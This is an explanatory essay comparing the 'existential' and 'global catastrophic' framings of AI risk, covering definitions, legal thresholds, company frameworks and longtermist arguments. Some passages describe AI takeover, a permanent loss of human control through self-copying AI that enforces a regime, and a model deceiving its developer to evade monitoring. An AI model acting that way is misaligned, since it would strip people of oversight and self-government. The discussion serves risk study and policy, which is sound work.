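# Should the dangers of AI be framed as global catastrophic risk or as existential risk?

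## What do "existential" and "global catastrophic" risk mean, and how are the words used for AI?

Researchers disagree about how to frame the worst dangers of artificial intelligence. Some want to study and govern them as global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which they define by the harm done to people and societies. Others follow the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord in treating existential risks, those that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, as a separate category.

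Existential risk is broader than extinction risk, the risk that no humans survive, because it also includes outcomes in which humanity survives but loses its long-term potential. The best-known critics of the existential frame, the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, ask the field to separate several questions it has treated as one, not simply to replace "existential" with "global catastrophic".

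### Existential risk

Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and later tightened its definition. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) applies it to any risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

Bostrom placed risks on a grid of scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person through a locality and the whole world to many generations, and finally to all or nearly all future generations ("pan-generational"). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) recounts the 2002 paper's examples of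 risks that fall short on one axis: the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, and a genocide is terminal for its victims but local. The grid doesn't show how likely a risk is, since probability would be a third axis.

Bostrom then sorted existential outcomes into four classes, and people can survive in three of them. He defined all four in relation to "technological maturity", the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Human extinction means dying out before that point. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilization collapses for good, levels off, or collapses and recovers in an endless cycle. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins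 them.

By this standard, even a peaceful and comfortable world that stopped developing a little above today's level would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object to this, among other things.

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential risk more briefly, as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This definition omits technological maturity but includes many of the same outcomes. Ord's examples include an environment so damaged that the survivors cannot rebuild civilization, and a world locked under a totalitarian regime.

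Other writers use "existential" more narrowly. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review written for the UN's disaster-reduction office, quote a definition from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It requires either the end of humanity or so many deaths that the survivors cannot regain current living standards. Their own definition is extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. Both definitions cover more than extinction, but neither clearly covers a world in which society remains intact but people are permanently unfree.

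In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers defining existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. The larger problem is that it leaves out outcomes that worry analysts just as much, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never returns, or a dictatorship that technology makes permanent. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for outcomes in which people go on existing, but keeps it for continuity with earlier work.

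The broad definition has its own problem, because it depends on permanence, which nobody can observe. Suppose an AI-backed regime takes over the world and looks unshakeable. An observer a year later would naturally call this an existential catastrophe, but would be wrong if the regime fell after sixty years. Greaves therefore explores a definition based on the loss of expected value, so that an event can qualify on the evidence available when it happens. The problem matters for the whole dispute, because the difference between an existential catastrophe and a terrible but recoverable one may depend on the distant future rather than on anything visible in the event.

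### Global catastrophic risk

There is no settled definition of GCR, and the proposed definitions differ by a factor of two hundred. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the book that established the term, first defined it loosely as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They then gave figures of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses. Sundaram and Mani call these figures relatively arbitrary but also the most widely used in the field.

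A threshold of 10 million deaths is low for a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues note that cancer kills about that many people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet nobody lists heart disease as a global catastrophic risk. They infer that the definition tacitly covers only new and sudden events, which would exclude slow processes. They also object that counting only deaths and dollars leaves out damage to governments or to quality of life.

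Later writers set a higher threshold for a global catastrophe. In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, defined it as the death of at least 10% of the world's population, which today would be about 820 million people. Kemp and colleagues (2022) raised the figure to 25% and added severe disruption of critical systems, such as food, within years or decades. They wanted a category for catastrophes without precedent, and the Black Death exceeded 10%. They call losses at the 10% level "global decimation".

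Past pandemics show how much the choice of threshold matters. On the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza killed 100 million people, which Sundaram and Mani give as 5.4% of humanity at the time. That is ten times Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths, but only about half of what the 10% rule requires. Covid-19 is below the 10 million threshold based on the 7 million reported deaths, but above it based on upper estimates of 20 million.

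In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh defined a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and pushes it into a significantly worse state, without specifying a number of deaths. This seems closer to what people mean by the word, but it is much harder to apply because one has to know how much a civilization can withstand before deciding whether an event qualifies.

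### Three AI cases

Suppose someone engineers a pandemic with the help of AI. It kills 15% of the world's people, some 1.2 billion, and societies recover over the following decades. By Bostrom's and Ord's definitions this is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity's potential survives. It is a GCR by the 10 million test and the 10% test, but not by Kemp and colleagues' test, even though it would be the deadliest event in history. Baum and Handoh's definition gives no clear answer, because the recovery suggests that the system's resilience held, but a world that has lost more than a billion people has surely changed state.

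An AI takeover that killed everyone would meet every death-based GCR test, and almost anyone would call it existential. Under Bostrom's definition, however, it might not count as extinction, because by "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens*, and the surviving machines would arguably qualify. The outcome would then belong under flawed realization, and whether it was flawed would depend on what the machines went on to do. Greaves accepts the implication that a takeover followed by large numbers of flourishing beings of some other kind need not be an existential catastrophe, though most people would find that hard to agree with. Anyone who wants the death of all humans to count in every case needs the plainer definition that explicitly names human extinction.

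The two terms differ over a permanent loss of human control in which few people die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this as an endpoint separate from extinction and from irreversible collapse. In their account, humanity loses meaningful influence over the course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining it, though people may stay alive and prosperous. They add that handing decisions to machines does not count as this endpoint if people keep the power to revise the arrangement.

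Such an outcome is existential under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, since humanity has lost its potential or no longer controls it. It does not qualify as a GCR under any definition that counts deaths. It does qualify under Baum and Handoh's definition if a lasting loss of self-government counts as a significantly worse state. It may not count as existential under the Future of Life Institute's definition, which is built around mass death.

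The literature often describes existential risks as the most extreme subset of GCRs, as Sundaram and Mani do in their introduction. The third case shows that this is true only under some definitions. If a GCR requires the death of a tenth of humanity, the two categories overlap and neither contains the other. Sundaram and Mani's own working definition rules out any overlap, because it makes GCRs less severe than existential risks and limits them to collapses from which recovery is possible. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly call a risk catastrophic when it affects around 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. They count people affected rather than people killed, so mass unemployment or AI-enabled surveillance of hundreds of millions can qualify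 as catastrophic.

### "Catastrophic" in law and company policy

The US Congress defined both terms in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, but neither definition matches the usual academic one. The Act, as Willis and colleagues quote it, limits existential risk to "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without a numerical threshold. Under American law, a permanent loss of human control with few deaths would therefore not be an existential catastrophe but would plausibly be a global one, which is the reverse of how academics usually classify it.

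The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks, and a research centre that RAND runs for the department carried it out. The RAND team read the Act broadly and included slow-building harms. They also considered well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths, partly because scholars disagree about what human extinction would consist of. The Act listed "emerging technologies" among the threats, and the team narrowed that category to AI and synthetic biology.

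They found that AI could amplify other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and pandemics. It could also destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, and might lead to human disempowerment. As of 2024, they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to show how likely or how bad any of this would be. They listed ways to respond to and recover from the other five hazards, but for AI they entered "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain to plan for.

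State laws on AI use "catastrophic" for much smaller harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models (the general-purpose systems that use the most computing power) to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Fifty people is about one sixteen-millionth of the number required by the 10% definition of GCR. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of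 its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost word for word the same definition (New York State Senate's amending bill, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The law has been enacted but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is built around "severe harm", with thresholds far above California's. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. In the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, Anthropic called the policy a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, illustrated catastrophic risks with figures on the same scale as OpenAI's. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's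 *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds by what a model can do, and refers to severe harm without specifying a number of victims.

The European Union's AI Act uses a different term, "systemic risk", for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. To qualify, a risk must be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Risk researchers normally use "systemic" for failures that pass from one part of a connected system to others. The EU's definition keeps the idea of spreading but centres on how capable the model is.

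| Where | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | 25% of humanity dead, plus disruption of critical systems | No figure |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | 10% of humanity dead | No figure |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
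| Anthropic, 2023 version | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California and New York | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| US Act of 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Severe harm | No figure | No figure |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure |

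Of the companies and legislatures covered here, only OpenAI gives a reason for where it set its threshold. It wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and says that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the EU's term but defines it in words very close to California's, as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from developing, storing, using or deploying its most advanced models. OpenAI presents the document as an account of how it meets both sets of rules, which suggests it probably wanted one definition that would work for both regulators.

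California's legislators explained why they acted but not why they set the threshold at 50 people. Their findings cite concern about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and the need to give the public and the government timely information without burdening smaller companies. The findings do not mention extinction, although the staff who analysed the bill quoted the well-known expert statement on extinction risk from AI. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In its later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the committee listed the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including narrower definitions. Those concerns cannot explain the new number, because lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 brings more incidents within the law.

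New York's wording changed for political reasons. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed dealt with "critical harms" to 100 or more people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that Hochul had reportedly threatened to replace the bill's entire text with California's or veto it, and that the sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's wording.

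The legal thresholds are much lower than the companies', even though company frameworks served as a foundation for these laws, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes. Legislators seem to have adopted the frameworks' general approach but not their scale of harm. The reason, again an inference, is probably that a disclosure law needs a threshold officials can apply to an actual incident, and a rule that took effect only after hundreds of millions of deaths would be useless to them. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, describes a similar habit across AI policy, in which institutions invoke a civilizational danger and then turn it into something auditors can measure.

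California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some of the danger. A model that escapes its developer's control meets the definition only if a single incident threatens more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A gradual and permanent loss of control in which few people die might never include such an incident. The duty to report "critical safety incidents" is somewhat broader. It covers any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk, which is defined by the same thresholds.

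## Why do longtermists put existential outcomes in a class of their own?

California's law measures a catastrophe by the casualties and damage from a single incident. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter greatly, think such a count can leave out almost everything a catastrophe destroys. Their argument starts from a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984.

### From Parfit to maxipok

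Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, although most people think the opposite. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If the whole possible history of civilization lasted a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. If 1% of people survived, humanity could still have the rest of that history.

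Bostrom estimated how many future lives are at stake. He assumed that at least a billion people could live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom regards this as a low estimate because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds, which would raise the number of future lives to 10^52 or more.

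Bostrom lists the moral assumptions behind the calculation: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Anyone who thinks that failing to create a happy person is no loss will reject the last assumption and leave most of the 10^16 lives out of the sum. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, also object that values like these do not represent what most people want.

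Bostrom derived from this a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule applies only when people act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and Bostrom accepts that there are other moral ends. Maxipok differs from maximin, the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since no action can rule out extinction, following maximin would mean acting as if extinction were coming.

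Arguments that don't rely on utilitarianism can lead to a similar conclusion. In *The Precipice*, Ord also appeals to what people owe to earlier generations, whose work would come to nothing, and to the virtues of a civilization, such as prudence and patience. He adds that humans may be the only beings in the universe capable of moral thought. These are reasons to think extinction much worse than a war with survivors, and they don't require an estimate of future lives. But they don't imply Bostrom's view that a minute change in existential risk outweighs millions of certain deaths.

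### Ord's estimates

In 2020 Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The largest risk was unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at 1 in 10. Ord gave 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These are one person's judgements, meant only to show the right order of magnitude. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord asked readers not to treat them as objective or precise.

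In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of the numbers had "moved that far". On AI, Ord thought it was bad that the largest technology companies had begun to race one another, but good that governments had begun to take the risk seriously. Ord also found it reassuring that the leading systems were now language models, which were not inherently agents pursuing goals. But in the interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord explained that developers now also train language models by reinforcement, rewarding them for success at a task, and that this has made them behave more like agents again. Ord called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now".

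### Would civilization recover?

Parfit's 99% war is by far the lesser disaster only if the survivors eventually rebuild. A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let a catastrophe kill D people, let r be the chance that civilization never recovers, and let F be the number of future lives at stake. The expected loss is then

D + rF.

If the catastrophe kills 90% of today's population, D is about 7.4 billion. With Bostrom's F of 10^16, the expected loss of future lives exceeds the immediate deaths once r is above about 1 in 1.35 million. If r is 1 in 1,000, the expected future loss is 10 trillion lives, more than a thousand times the immediate deaths.

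So someone who accepts Bostrom's F also has a strong reason to prevent catastrophes that look recoverable. They could ignore the effect on the future only if they were more than 99.9999% sure that civilization would recover, and nobody has evidence that good. As Bostrom observes in another context, an analysis that gives a disaster a tiny probability may contain a hidden mistake, and the mistake can easily be more likely than the disaster.

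The formula crudely counts all of F as lost if civilization never recovers, although people who never rebuild industry would still have lives. The world held roughly a billion people in 1800, the population Bostrom's low estimate assumes. A permanent return to farming might therefore reduce the quality of future lives more than their number, and it would rule out the far larger futures that depend on advanced technology.

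Most writers on the subject expect civilization to recover from a collapse. Bostrom thinks survivors would probably rebuild after even a complete one, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why the survivors would fail. Ord knew of no scientific pathway by which a war with current nuclear arsenals would cause extinction, and of no "solid story" about how it could permanently end civilization. But he expected the arsenals to grow.

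The researcher Luisa Rodriguez assessed how likely humanity would be to go extinct within about a generation in three cases. Rodriguez thinks extinction is exceedingly unlikely if half the population dies and infrastructure stays intact, very unlikely if 90% die, with heavy damage and a nuclear winter, and still fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

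These judgements rest partly on what would survive a collapse. Survivors could live on stored food for a year or more while they learned to farm and fish. One worrying precedent is that European explorers, such as those on the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, were fit and well supplied but died because they lacked local knowledge. Rodriguez replies that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, many of whom already have the skills they would need.

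Rodriguez also makes a numerical argument. If 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, that chance rises to 45%. These calculations assume that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would make extinction more likely than they suggest.

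Humanity could survive a collapse without recovering from it, and Rodriguez left permanent stagnation and lasting dystopia for later work. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill thinks civilization would probably re-industrialize even after losing 99% of its people, but worries that this would be harder once easily reached coal has run out. Haydn Belfield, who has written a chapter on collapse and recovery, considers unrecoverable collapse unlikely but cannot rule it out, and is more concerned about which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. Kemp is gloomier, arguing in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that people in earlier collapses could often go back to farming, whereas most people now depend on a global infrastructure they could not replace.

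Recovery might also bring back the original danger. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on what follows a catastrophe, defines recovery as regaining technology up to the point where a civilization could again destroy itself. Its author complains that researchers have asked whether civilization would get that far but have hardly looked at what would happen next. The evidence is also thin. No past collapse was global, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours remarks in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that no university has a department for the subject.

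### Why losing control to AI may be harder to reverse

A pandemic eventually ends, and its survivors inherit land, tools and books. After an AI takeover, the system that caused the disaster would still exist and could act against many groups of survivors at once. Rodriguez's calculation about separate groups would then give little reassurance.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and a co-author at the research organisation Forethought, describes how such a situation could become permanent. Human regimes change because rulers die and their successors want different things. A digital agent can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload earlier versions to check that its goals haven't drifted. An AI system charged with enforcing a constitution could therefore do so indefinitely, whether the constitution served the AI's own goals or a human dictator's. The dictator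 could start with an insecure hold on power, since ten years of rule might be enough to gain another twenty, and those twenty might be enough to develop the AI.

In the formula, a bloodless takeover has a D close to zero and an r that may be close to 1, while a pandemic that kills most of humanity has an enormous D and probably a small r. This contrast is the strongest argument for a separate existential category, because ranking the two events by death toll would make the pandemic look worse, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about F. But nobody has observed a regime of this kind, and the argument depends on it facing no serious rival.

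### What if the risk never falls?

In a blog post titled *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad agrees that the survivors of Parfit's 99% war would probably rebuild. His objection concerns how long the future is likely to last, and a total utilitarian could accept every step of it. The journal article of the same name sets out the objection in full.

Thorstad starts with a simple model that comes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, p. Every such catastrophe means extinction. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − p)^i, so the expected value of the future is

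v[(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + …] = v(1 − p)/p.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone now cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from p to (1 − f)p, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fp. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − p)/p for the expected future after it, and these add up to v/p. The value of the action is therefore

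fp × v/p = fv.

The value of a given proportional cut in this century's risk does not depend on p, the level of risk. When p is high, the cut removes more risk but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing it completely is worth only one century.

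This also changes the argument about recovery. If 8.2 billion people live hundred-year lives, there will be about 33 billion lives over four centuries, compared with Bostrom's 10^16. r would then have to exceed about a fifth for the future loss to outweigh 7.4 billion immediate deaths, compared with 1 in 1.35 million using Bostrom's figure.

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 requires humanity to last ten million centuries. For even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the average risk below about 2 in a million per century. A forum post titled *Summary* describes another paper, in which Thorstad argues that the leading models inflate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude because they leave out important factors.

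More generous assumptions help only a little if the risk stays at 20%. In the simple model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v. If the value of each century rises in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the same cut is worth 0.5v. If it rises with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century is worth only five-ninths of v in the simple model.

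Defenders need a "time of perils", a short dangerous period after which risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die anyway, so it makes more sense to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

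If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk per century then drops to q, the value of the action becomes

fv[1 − (1 − p)^N] + fp(1 − p)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The part before the plus sign can never exceed v. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. Thorstad's results for a 10% cut, with a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period, are as follows:

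| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Defenders give several reasons to expect risk to fall. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and reach "existential security", a state in which institutions and treaties keep the risk low. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. Some countries already hold more than 5% of the world's people, so acting for all of humanity would give them at most twenty times as many people to protect, and the argument needs a far larger change. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, when the worst risks come from new technology, and that the model assumes societies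 will spend optimally. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 per century, and a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most here, as too large for the article. This argument is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. The mechanism in *Beyond Existential Risk* would do this, since an AI system that can enforce a constitution indefinitely could also enforce a ban on bioweapons. The same mechanism would also make a bad regime permanent. If AI brings lasting stability of either kind, the risk will not stay constant, and the simple model is a poor guide to this century.

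Constant risk is a strong assumption. One modeller, in the forum discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, agrees that risk is unlikely to stay the same over long eras and would prefer a version in which it declines. Defenders don't have to be confident of a decline, either. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 1 in 10 million per century, Thorstad's formula puts the value of a 10% cut at about 160,000v. Someone who gives this scenario a 1% chance should still value the cut at about 1,600v. But the case for priority then depends on a small probability of an enormous benefit, which many people distrust as a basis for decisions.

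Reducing the risk can still have great value under Thorstad's argument, because fv can be large. Counting only present lives, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that a 0.1% cut would save more than eight million lives in expectation. But under the simple model the value is no longer astronomical, which removes the reason for ranking existential risk above everything else.

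### An objection from within longtermism

*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that the far future matters most and rejects maxipok all the same. Its argument is that people can also make the future better or worse in ways that fall short of existential catastrophe. Let P be the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The letter b marks what happens if nobody acts, and x what happens if someone takes the action. Counting a catastrophe as worth roughly zero, the action's value is

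(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after the plus sign is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

The main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can build weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also make societies permanently less diverse and more authoritarian, lowering the value of the future by 5%. If the future without such a government has a value of 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, a gain of 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), a loss of 0.05. The result is a net loss of 4% of the value of a safe future, yet anyone following maxipok would choose the world government.

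The result depends on the numbers. If the same government removed a 10% risk, Ord's figure for unaligned AI, the gain would be 0.10 and the loss 0.05, so maxipok would give the right answer. The example also works only if a 5% loss is too small to count as "drastic". A world government that destroyed most of the future's value would itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, and maxipok would be a reason to reject it.

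Bostrom defends maxipok by arguing that futures tend to be either very good or very bad, with little in between. If so, nearly all the value of any action comes from moving the world out of the bad group, and maxipok works well. He suggested that many reasonably good civilizations would move towards the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* counters that a dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might take steps to avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide the resources of space, some using them well and others badly, so the future could have any value between the extremes.

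Another defence is that only extinction has lasting effects, because later events eventually cancel out the effects of everything else. This would justify a narrower rule than maxipok: maximise the chance that a civilization descended from humans survives. It would also remove the longtermist reason to work on AI alignment, because machines that replaced humanity would carry on such a civilization. MacAskill and his co-author reject this view too. They think this century is at least as likely to make some values or institutions permanent as it is to end in extinction. They still consider existential risk important, but would also prioritise any decision that changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand.

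## What do the critics want in place of the existential frame?

*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Bostrom's rule but keeps the premise that the far future matters most. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp ask whether the study of catastrophe should depend on that premise. Both were insiders when the preprint came out in 2021. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). A revised version appeared as a book chapter in 2024.

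### The charges against the techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the techno-utopian approach and say it combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in exploring forms of life beyond present-day humans, such as enhanced humans or digital minds. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when they live. Strong longtermists think we should make today's most important choices based on their effects on the far future. Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual authors match only in part.

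Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold these beliefs. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are only a fraction of those. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Neither survey covered the general public, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be correct. They worry that one small group's values will determine which risks everyone runs, when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

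They also find humanity's "potential" too vague to measure. Ord wants humanity first to reach existential security and then to hold a "long reflection" on what its potential is. But people need some idea of that potential before they can tell what threatens it. The definition also doesn't specify how much potential must be at stake, or how sure anyone must be that the loss is permanent, so two analysts with the same evidence can classify a risk differently. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, so researchers can identify some threats without agreeing on an ideal future. But it is much harder to get people to agree about a world without industry.

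The critics argue that separating catastrophic from existential risk requires knowledge nobody has. Economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead, and this distinction depends on forecasting whether civilization would ever recover. This is a good objection to sorting hazards into two categories. It is weaker against a longtermist who works with probabilities, because the formula D + rF already allows for the chance that civilization never recovers.

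Cremer and Kemp think the existential frame favours hazards for which someone can imagine a complete story ending in everyone's death. AI therefore ranks above climate change, although there is far more data on climate change. They would rather ask how much a process adds to the overall chance of extinction, in a world with particular weaknesses. That seems a better question, but ranking hazards by the quality of the evidence is also flawed, because a new technology will always have a shorter record than an old one, however dangerous it is. The complaint is also dated, since companies now test their models for some of the abilities that were speculative in 2021, though RAND found little rigorous modelling of AI catastrophe as recently as two years ago.

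Finally, Cremer and Kemp argue that governments could use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers. In the United States, the threat of sudden nuclear war gave the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. They see a similar danger in Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which supposes that some future invention will by default devastate civilization. Bostrom argues that preventing this could require worldwide surveillance, perhaps with cameras that everyone has to wear.

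Readers of the *Democratising Risk* forum post, which accompanied the preprint, objected that Bostrom offers this only as a hypothesis and discusses the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer answered that what matters is how readers use the idea, and that Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. The objection is right that Bostrom wasn't recommending surveillance now, but a government looking for a pretext may overlook his conditions.

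Replacing the word "existential" would not remove this danger. Cremer and Kemp's own examples include the Patriot Act, which the US adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those attacks were far below any academic threshold for a global catastrophe.

### Four subjects and a democratic check

Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to separate four subjects that they think existing definitions run together:

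- **Extinction ethics** asks how good or bad human extinction would be under different moral views.
- **Existential ethics** asks the same about different forms of society, both now and in the far future.
- **The study of catastrophic risks** covers what contributes to global catastrophes and how probable they are.
- **The study of extinction risks** covers what contributes to the probability of human extinction, including global catastrophes.

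The two kinds of ethics are mainly work for philosophers, and scientists can analyse catastrophic and extinction risks without waiting for them to agree. The present confusion has repeatedly led journalists to misreport Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction alone.

The scheme works well for an AI that kills everyone and for an AI-assisted pandemic. It works less well for a permanent loss of control in which few people die, because that outcome isn't extinction, and existential ethics is a way to judge whether it would be bad, not to estimate how likely it is. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that are unacceptable under most moral theories, whose likelihood researchers could then estimate. An AI-backed tyranny would qualify. A prosperous population that has handed everything to machines might not, because moral theories differ on whether that would be bad.

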